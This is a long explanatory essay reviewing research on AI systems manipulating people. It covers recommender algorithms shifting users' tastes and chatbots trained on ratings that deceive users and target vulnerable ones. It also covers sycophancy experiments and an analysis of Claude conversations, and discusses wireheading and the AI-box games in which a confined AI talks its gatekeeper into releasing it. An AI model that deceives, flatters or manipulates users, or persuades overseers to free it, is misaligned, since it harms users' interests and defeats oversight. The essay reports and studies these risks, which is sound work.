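A manipulative feed is hard to tell from one that simply serves its users well. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) proposed distinguishing them by comparing the real algorithm with the same algorithm trained in a world where its recommendations have no effect on what users later want. If the real algorithm ever makes a different recommendation in the same situation, it is exploiting its influence over the user, which they called user tampering. Nobody can create that other world for real people, so the test is mainly useful in simulations and as a way of thinking about the problem.

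They then trained an algorithm by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the most reward. The algorithm made thirty recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing items and 10 per cent of the others. Seeing items from the opposing side made users more likely to click on items from their own, up to a limit of 75 per cent. The researchers based this effect on studies of polarisation, but said they had greatly simplified it.

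The algorithm first tested which side the user was on. For roughly the second quarter of the session, it mostly showed material from the other side, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half, it collected clicks on material from the user's own side, which the user now liked more than before. It did the same with users it had not been trained on. It showed centrists what they already liked, because it could not gain by changing them.

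This strategy earned very little more reward than a crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this worrying, because the training arrived at the manipulative strategy every time they repeated it, even though the simpler one did about as well. But the small difference also suggests that a company could sometimes forbid the strategy without losing much.

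The harm was greater in a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy, and some tastes made their choices more predictable than others. The researchers compared a myopic algorithm with one trained on long-term engagement, then added a penalty for changing users' tastes.

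| Algorithm | Engagement | The same choices, judged by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term algorithm got about 30 per cent more engagement than the myopic one, by leading people to choose things that were worthless by their original standards. The myopic algorithm pushed tastes in the same direction but less far, so some of the drift happens without planning. The penalty solved most of the problem in this simulation. It also reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues described as slight but that few companies would accept voluntarily.

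They also had to decide which changes the penalty should treat as bad. They penalised departures from users' original tastes, and from the tastes users would have developed if the feed had chosen items at random. This is a reasonable start, but it would also penalise a feed for introducing someone to jazz, even if they loved it.

The researchers acknowledged that they had chosen a setting in which the incentive would appear, and they wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". But CITRIS, a University of California research institute, announced that the study "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences". Readers would reasonably have thought this meant the feeds on their own phones.

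### Experiments on real feeds

In a large experiment during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched off the ranking algorithm for some Facebook users. The results, published in 2023, showed no measurable effect on users' political attitudes, according to Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right?*

That is weaker evidence against strong versions of Russell's claim than it might seem, because if years of ranked feeds had already changed people, removing the ranking for a while might not change them back. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that the earlier experiments could not detect such effects.

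Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, dealt with this by testing switches in both directions. X lets its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks. Some had been using the ranked feed and others the chronological one.

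Switching the algorithm off had little effect, as at Facebook, but switching it on changed users' political opinions. According to the paper, those users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, gave the effects on political opinion as 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*. A shift of 0.1 would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Widmer called such effects small, but pointed out that they took only seven weeks and people have used these feeds for years.

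So a feed can change its users' opinions, and the change can last after the algorithm is turned off. But the details don't fit Russell's mechanism well. He expected algorithms to make people more extreme, which for a left-wing user would presumably mean further left. On X, the average opinion moved to the right, and the researchers found no detectable effect on which party people identified with. They thought the change lasted partly because people had started following conservative activists' accounts and kept following them after the algorithm was off. That resembles Freitas-Groff's YouTube channel more than a change in what somebody wants. X's algorithm might also favour conservative posts simply because they attract more clicks today, which a myopic system would do too, so the experiment can't show that changing people improved the algorithm's results.

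*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, the researchers used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved these up or down in participants' feeds. Northeastern University reports that people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points cooler. The experiment shows that ranking can affect people's feelings within days. But the researchers chose which way to move the posts, so it doesn't show how an algorithm rewarded for clicks would change those feelings.

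*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a randomised experiment on Twitter, is more informative about whether algorithms change users' tastes. Compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's engagement ranking showed more emotional and hostile posts, which users said made them feel worse about their political opponents. Yet users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose. If the algorithm had changed their tastes to suit its selections, one would expect them to like those selections. The result looks more like the familiar problem of people clicking on things they don't want to see.

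The wider literature is also unclear. Jonathan Stray is a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley centre that Russell founded. In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) called the evidence for the popular ideas of filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes mixed, partly because almost every study seems to define them differently.

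### Chatbots and the gullible two per cent

Chatbots can adapt to each user much more closely than a feed can, because users tell them so much. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the chatbot on the ones with especially good or bad ratings.

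They did this in four settings. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system failed without the user being able to see it. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky for the first time. In the fourth, users discussed politics with the chatbot. The researchers chose these settings because they expected problems there, and problems appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapist encouraged drug use, the booking assistant claimed to have bought the ticket, and the political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme views.

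The third setting comes closest to Russell's argument, because the chatbot in effect raised its ratings by changing the users who gave them. These users were undecided about the risky act, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, which greatly increased the number who went ahead. The researchers admit that this setting is unrealistic.

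At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is also unrealistic, so the researchers ran a version of the therapist setting in which only 2 per cent of users did. These users' backgrounds hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while everyone else seemed independent and rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2 per cent and to treat the rest properly. This happened even when the backgrounds did not describe anyone as gullible.

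Ratings from the 98 per cent of users who like sensible advice do not protect the 2 per cent who like harmful encouragement if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. Suppose each user gives one point to a reply they like and takes one away for a reply they dislike. A chatbot that cannot tell users apart averages 0.96 points by always giving sensible advice and −0.96 by always encouraging harm, so it learns to give sensible advice. A chatbot that can tell them apart gets a full point from everyone by giving each group the replies it likes. The gain is only 0.04 points per user, but training still pushes towards it.

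Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the problem. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same on them as before training. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up three quarters of the training material. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training was more promising, but it sometimes made the manipulation subtler. The booking assistant stopped lying about tickets and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather in New York.

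These results are good evidence that ratings can teach a model to single out vulnerable users, at least when such users reliably reward it for harming them. They don't show how many real people give ratings like that, or whether the pattern would persist among the millions of mixed signals a company collects. Williams and colleagues did not test their models on real people, partly for ethical reasons. They repeated the main finding with larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family. Training on up to ten steps of a conversation did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attributed this to unstable training, but the experiment still doesn't support the part of the theory about long horizons.

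The GPT-4o update, which OpenAI also trained partly on such ratings, flattered too many people to go unnoticed. A model that flattered only one user in fifty would have been much harder to catch, and OpenAI's A/B test would have been even less likely to reveal the problem.

### Who trains over long horizons

There is documentary evidence that companies optimize feeds for engagement well beyond the next click. Carroll and colleagues describe training for long-term engagement as a growing trend, and cite work at YouTube and Meta that used reinforcement learning and substantially improved results. One reply to the same question on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed to a paper on Facebook using reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, but added that a myopic method might have done just as well. The conditions for Russell's mechanism therefore exist in commercial products.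 However, no published experiment shows that any of these systems improved its results by changing what its users wanted, so the evidence does not yet establish Russell's 2019 claim that this was already happening.

There is less public evidence about chatbots. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI described in 2025 apply to single replies, and there is no clear public case of a company training a chatbot on rewards that span weeks or months. That could change. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a sensible remedy for flattery that pleases at once and disappoints later. But it also moves the system closer to the thirty-round version of the click example, where the system can earn more reward by changing the user. Asking users after six months whether they are satisfied would not remove the danger, because their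 answers would reflect whatever tastes they had by then.

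## Pleasing users at their own expense: wireheading

A system rewarded for people's approval can wirehead them by making them feel they have succeeded when they haven't, so it may not need to change what they want. Alignment researchers were arguing about this well before anyone trained a chatbot on ratings.

In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would press a lever to send a current into their own brains. A rat that has eaten enough loses interest in food, but the current doesn't seem to satisfy it in the same way, so it keeps pressing. The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in 1969 for people who stimulate their own brains this way.

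AI researchers borrowed the word "wireheading" to describe machines that take control of their own reward. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each minute its camera shows no dirt. It can earn points by sweeping the floor or by pointing the camera at the ceiling. If it instead earns a point whenever its owner smiles, the owner replaces the camera as the source of the reward. The robot can then earn points by doing anything that makes the owner smile, including falsely reporting that the floor is clean.

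### The argument about smiles

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use these machines to reward more intelligent ones whenever people were happy. In a draft chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory, since an AI clever enough to control a galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face.

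In *Magical Categories*, in August 2008, Yudkowsky replied that an AI cannot learn what people mean from examples alone. Suppose an AI has seen photographs of smiles, labelled as good, and of frowns, cats and a boat, labelled as bad. One rule that fits all the photographs counts only human smiles as good, while another also counts molecular smiley faces, which the AI has never seen. People know which rule they meant because they know what they want, but the photographs don't contain that information. He added that even recognising human smiles perfectly would not help, because a powerful enough AI could wire real faces into a permanent smile and make copies of them.

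Hibbard was closer to right about recognition, since current models easily tell a person's smile from a drawing of one. The second point still holds, because a real smile can be poor evidence that someone's life is going well. Hibbard himself later found a related fault in his proposal, which by 2008 was that an AI should value people's "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that such an AI would modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily, which is preference shaping.

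Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a similar example, in which an AI with the goal "make us smile" paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent grins. IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, summarises how the AI responds when its instructions change. If the programmers forbid direct interference with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is to make people happy, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres, as in the rat experiments.

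All these stories depend on an AI having power over human bodies. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI appears to work correctly while it is weak, because then "it could only generate smiles by pleasing its programmers". Chatbots are still at roughly that stage, since they affect their users mainly through words.

### Temptation without superintelligence

An older post by Yudkowsky, *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (16 March 2007), comes closer to what happened. It is about ordinary companies. A superstimulus triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything in the environment where the response evolved. Tastiness was once a sign of healthy food, but a candy bar contains more sugar, salt and fat than anything a hunter-gatherer could find.

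Yudkowsky applied this to online games. At least three people had died after playing them for days without rest. He suggested that competition pushes game makers to harm even the customers they need to keep paying, because a game 5 per cent more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. He also doubted that regulators would help, because their careers give them more reason to act on failures dramatic enough for the newspapers than on products that do many people a little harm. His account of why people give in is weaker, because it treats willpower as a supply that runs down with use, and psychologists have since struggled to replicate the findings behind that idea.

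Candy and games harm people in obvious ways, so they don't show whether a false pleasure is bad in itself. The philosopher Robert Nozick tested this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a thought experiment about a machine that stimulates a person's brain. The person floats in a tank, convinced they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do these things as well as feel as if they were doing them. If he is right, a happily deceived user has lost something even if nothing else goes wrong. But people might refuse only because they are attached to the life they already have, and someone who learned they had been in the tank all along might choose to stay.

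We can usually judge chatbot cases without deciding whether anything besides pleasure matters. Someone in an experience machine's tank has their needs met, but someone whose chatbot praises a bad business plan still has to live on what the business earns. Even a person who cares only about pleasure can object to that praise.

### Do people like what harms them?

The argument holds only if people give high ratings to something that leaves them worse off, and keep coming back to it. An experiment testing this has to measure how much people like it separately from how much it harms them.

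Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how AI models respond to people's accounts of their quarrels. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, eleven AI models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

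The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model either to justify or to condemn what the person had done.

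People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to the critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change. They rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. When participants in the imagined quarrels wrote to the other person, half apologised or admitted fault after a flattering reply, compared with three quarters after a critical one. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply changed the effect on their judgement.

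A weakness of the live experiment is that it compared a flattering chatbot with a harshly critical one, so the criticism may have caused some of the difference. The preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the critical chatbot's instructions, which told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody knew who had been in the right in the real quarrels, so it is also possible that some of the people who became less willing to apologise had nothing to apologise for.

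*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison that the earlier study lacked. Cheng and Lee worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. The researchers made a neutral chatbot by using a second model to remove validating language from its replies. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

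The flattered group felt better understood than the neutral group, and became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group). But they spent no less time with other people, and their general mood and intellectual humility were no different. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make them blame the other party more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a neutral conversation did. This result makes it more likely that the scold was responsible for part of the earlier effect, although the questions differed from those in the earlier experiments.

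Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one, typically because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. So the premise holds in a mild form, since a small majority prefers flattery and its measured harm over three weeks is a fifth of a point on a measure that the researchers had marked as exploratory.

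An AI that pleases people at first may not keep them coming back, because the pleasure may wear off. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had about 2,000 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder towards the user. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. Yet people grew sadder about ending the conversations, particularly in the final week and with the warm versions, and the month of conversations had no detectable benefit for their mental or social health.

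People who want something more while enjoying it less are behaving somewhat like the rats. However, the warmest versions were less appealing than moderately warm ones, so a company that kept adding warmth would lose users' favour. Kirk and colleagues also conclude that first impressions, which developers typically use in training, overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later.

### A week of conversations with Claude

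*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from ordinary use, based on 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma had also led the 2023 tests of sycophancy. To protect privacy, Claude models read and graded the conversations and summarised the patterns.

The study looked for disempowerment, which it defines as having false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

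| Kind | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

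The highest rate of severe cases was about one in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases a day. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

These rates are rough. The last column is probably too low, because it includes only people who revealed the result in the same conversation. The severe rates could be too high or too low. Claude's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels. Severe cases are so rare that Claude would noticeably inflate their rate by grading even a small share of moderate cases as severe.

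Users' ratings are the most direct evidence about wireheading. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief were also rated above average. But ratings were far below average where users had acted against their own values or accepted judgements that weren't theirs. The signs that this had happened often included regret. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me".

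So approval seems to fall once the user discovers the harm. Someone who still believes the falsehood gives a thumbs-up. A company that relied on ratings would learn about the messages people regretted but almost nothing about the false beliefs. The evidence is incomplete because only some users rate their conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether training would pass this preference on to the model. They used a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. The replies it picked were about as disempowering as the rest. So the scoring model didn't favour disempowering replies the way users seemed to, but it didn't penalise them either.

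### Praise in place of electrodes

Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with something the user already suspected, and less often by inventing claims outright. Users who had come to accept a false theory felt as if they had understood something. They thanked Claude for opening their eyes, or wrote that the pieces of the puzzle were fitting together.

Praise and insight please people only if they believe them, whereas an electrode would work regardless of belief. A blunt friend or a bank statement can therefore end the pleasure, which is also far weaker than the bliss in the thought experiments. The users also took an active part. Most of those with distorted beliefs asked for confirmation and built on the answers, while Bostrom's victims only choose a goal badly.

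The thought experiments were right that a system can win approval without doing any good, and that the approval will then hide the failure. They were wrong about the means, and anyone who took them literally would have watched for an AI seizing control of people's bodies. The 2007 post deserves more credit because it describes willing customers, competing companies and products that become a little more tempting each year. However, Yudkowsky was writing about games and didn't mention chatbots.

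### Three hard cases

A dying man asks whether his estranged daughter has forgiven him. His nurse knows she hasn't, but says yes. He feels forgiven when he isn't, which fits the definition of wireheading exactly, though many people would call the lie kind. But if he has a month left and a phone call might bring his daughter to him, the lie could keep him from a real reconciliation. False comfort does more harm the more a person could still have done with the truth, and most chatbot users have years left to act on it.

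Role-play is easier to judge. A user who asks a chatbot to play a royal court that hails him as king isn't being wireheaded, because he doesn't take the praise as evidence of anything. That changes if he begins to believe it. Sharma and colleagues describe one group of conversations in which users had severe romantic attachments to an AI. More than half of these users insisted that the relationship was real and not role-play.

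The third case is someone who plays a game until he loses his job. He knows his score and knows it is only a game, so he hasn't received a false signal. He can't stop, which is closer to dependence. Under Yudkowsky's argument about candy, this would still be wireheading, since the pleasure of making progress presumably evolved to reward useful skills. But by that standard a keen amateur footballer is wireheading too, which makes the word too broad to be much use.

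### Who decides that a user is worse off?

Many people would reply that chatbots give adults what they want, and that outsiders should not overrule them. A woman who asks for reassurance after a quarrel with her sister has not asked how a Reddit forum would judge her. Cheng's group counts it as a harm when people become less willing to apologise, a moral view that not everyone shares. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others is not bad in itself, and that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

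Yudkowsky took this objection seriously in 2007, and wrote of a "right to be tempted". One commenter on his post argued that people who know their weaknesses can arrange their lives around them, for instance by working somewhere without a candy machine. The commenter added that this is generally good enough in economists' models, unless people underestimate their weaknesses. Another commenter said they had never bought World of Warcraft for fear of getting hooked.

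This defence works only if people can tell when a chatbot is flattering them. Participants in Cheng's live experiment described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a warning in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 participants discuss a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot. Some participants saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

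People who saw the warning trusted the chatbot slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it again, so some of the demand for flattery depends on people not recognising it. But they were about as sure that they were right as people who saw no warning, and no more willing to make amends. Everyone in the experiment talked to a flattering chatbot, so it can't show how much influence the warning could have removed. Still, it suggests that knowing about flattery does little to protect people from it.

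None of this would justify forbidding adults to use a flattering chatbot, but changing the default is much easier to justify. A company has to give its chatbot some default manner, and if it chooses candour, users who prefer encouragement can ask for it. Users' own regrets are also a fairer standard than an outsider's opinion, although some users never have regrets and others have them too late.

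The argument that users choose freely is weakest for people in a crisis. About one in 300 of the conversations in Sharma's sample showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as acute distress or immediate danger. Those conversations had a higher potential for disempowerment, and disempowerment was also more likely to have already happened in them.

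## Persuasion beyond human ability

The boldest warning about persuasion is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything, even someone who knew what the AI was trying to do and had already decided to refuse.

### The AI in the box

Yudkowsky devised his 2002 role-plays to answer people who thought a dangerous AI would be harmless in a sealed computer if it could only exchange text with its makers, because they could always refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI for at least two hours against anyone who would play the gatekeeper, and to pay them if they kept him in. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out.

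After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules. The gatekeeper had to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the words that released it didn't count. The person playing the AI could promise or threaten anything within the story but could not offer real money. The gatekeeper had to keep talking, but could argue badly, drop out of character or refuse to be convinced. Neither player could reveal what had happened, because onlookers who knew the winning argument would insist that it wouldn't have worked on them.

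The games were a reasonable answer to people who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. One success is enough to show that such confidence can be misplaced, and if a human can manage it, a much more intelligent AI presumably could too. But the games are a poor measure of how often persuasion would work. Yudkowsky himself called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. He lost the last two games, after people had begun offering to pay him thousands of dollars if he won, and critics concluded that his methods failed once the gatekeeper had money at stake. But these later opponents also seemed to him more curious than convinced that they couldn't be persuaded, so the stakes were not the only difference. Other people have played since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper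 — and lost* describes one player's experience.

Bostrom gave the idea a larger role in *Superintelligence*. An AI with the superpower of social manipulation could persuade its gatekeepers to release it, recruit human supporters, and influence what governments and organisations do. This could be decisive because an AI without a body could get people to carry out physical tasks for it. Bostrom was describing a system far beyond any that exists, so experiments on current models can't refute him, though they can show whether machines overtake people at persuasion and how much difference that makes.

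### A test with a probability attached

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes proposed a practical test. A person learns that they will talk to an AI that has a simulated face, can produce realistic fake videos, and may be lying. They then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if the person has about an even chance of coming to trust it over other sources of information and still preferring it for the next few days.

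Barnes called this "highly competent persuasion" and gave it a probability of 15 per cent, half of what she gave an AI companion or assistant with strong influence over its user. The figure was her estimate of the chance that such a system would be technically possible, whether or not anyone built it, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could make strategic plans over long periods. She thought persuasion would matter less by itself once AI could plan this well, because it would then have many other ways to gain power.

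She took the possibility seriously mainly because training data would be cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations, each followed by a question about what the person now thinks. She also pointed out that people with certain kinds of brain damage become completely convinced of absurd things, such as that impostors have replaced their family. Strong conviction apparently doesn't require evidence, although producing a particular belief on demand seems much harder. The AI also wouldn't have to persuade people permanently, as long as they talked to it again before the effect wore off.

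### Why people might be hard to persuade

Barnes also put the case against. People have always tried to manipulate one another, and anyone easily talked out of food or allies would have tended to leave fewer descendants, so evolution should have left few easy ways to do it. Deliberate attempts to find such ways have gone badly. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War mind-control programme, achieved little, though Barnes's impression was that the CIA had not run it very well. Political campaigns don't seem to do much better. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and the measurable effects of propaganda that Barnes found were typically one or two percentage points of the vote.

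The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier developed the evolutionary argument at length in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). If communication usually harmed listeners, they would have stopped listening, so people must have ways of sorting useful messages from harmful ones, which Mercier calls open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and keep track of who has been reliable. On his account, they reject good information more often than they accept bad information, and propaganda works mainly on those who already partly agree with it. He also argues that people who are tired or distracted default to scepticism rather than gullibility. If so, an AI could not persuade people of much simply by overwhelming them.

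Mercier expects good arguments to change people's minds, so an AI that persuades people with better arguments would not be evidence against his view.

Barnes replied to the evidence from campaigns that a canvasser gets a few minutes with each voter, while a husband or wife gets years and probably has far more influence. Campaigns lack time for personal conversation, which AI can supply in almost unlimited amounts. An AI no more persuasive than an ordinary person could therefore have a large effect, especially through long relationships. The evolutionary argument also has a gap, because evolution can only have prepared people for persuaders who resembled other people, not for one that can produce a page of statistics in under a second.

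The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a lower level of persuasive ability would be enough. Lenin and Bonaparte came to rule whole countries, so an AI as persuasive as they were could find several ambitious people and help them do the same. Such men were also lucky, and Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance. The post responds that an AI could wait too, and could back several candidates at once. One commenter thought that AI would surpass people at mathematics long before persuasion, because evolution had selected much more strongly for persuasion. Another pointed out that Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as words.

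### Debates, elections and conspiracy theories

The first experiments tested AI against ordinary people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people take part in 600 ten-minute debates on subjects such as school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see personal details such as the participant's age, education and politics.

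When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that a participant would come to agree more with the other side were 81 per cent higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. This implies that GPT-4 would be the more persuasive in 64 per cent (1.81/2.81) of cases where the two differed. Without the details, the odds were 22 per cent higher with GPT-4, a difference that could easily have been chance. Human opponents got no detectable benefit from the details.

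The paper originally reported that personal details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim after finding a calculation error. The effect may still be real, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was also at an unusual disadvantage in the debates, because the researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than the humans did.

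Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of that increase remained a month later. They put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Support rose most among people who had opposed the candidate. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, opinions moved by more than ten points, perhaps because fewer people had settled views on it.

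These results fit Barnes's reply about time fairly well. Even a short personal conversation persuaded people more than an advert typically does, and firm loyalties still limited the effect.

Conspiracy beliefs are a harder test because believers have usually heard the objections before. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 believers to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the particular evidence each person found convincing. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

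Mercier could reasonably cite this result in support of his view, since people changed their minds when they heard relevant and accurate reasons. This is persuasion without manipulation, and arguably the best use of persuasive AI anyone has demonstrated. But in 2026 Costello and others reported that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

### What makes a model persuasive

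The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. The researchers measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and compared people who had talked to a persuasive model with people who hadn't. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model for GPT-4o, and 52 per cent more persuasive for GPT-4.5.

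Larger models were modestly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the later one differently after the first stage. To get 3.5 points from size alone, a developer would need roughly 160 times as much computing power (10 to the power of 3.5/1.59).

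The team also tried training for persuasion directly. They trained a scoring model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the other person's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least twelve possible replies at every turn and sent the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points for open models, whose weights anyone can download, and made a small one as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 for models that companies had already trained heavily. The experiment used about a five-hundredth of the 30 million conversations Barnes had imagined, so it doesn't show what her $100 million would buy.

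Giving models personal information about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by less than half a point. Instructing them to provide plenty of facts and evidence made them 2.3 points more persuasive than just telling them to "be as persuasive as you can". Instructions to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or listen sympathetically were less effective than the instruction to provide facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

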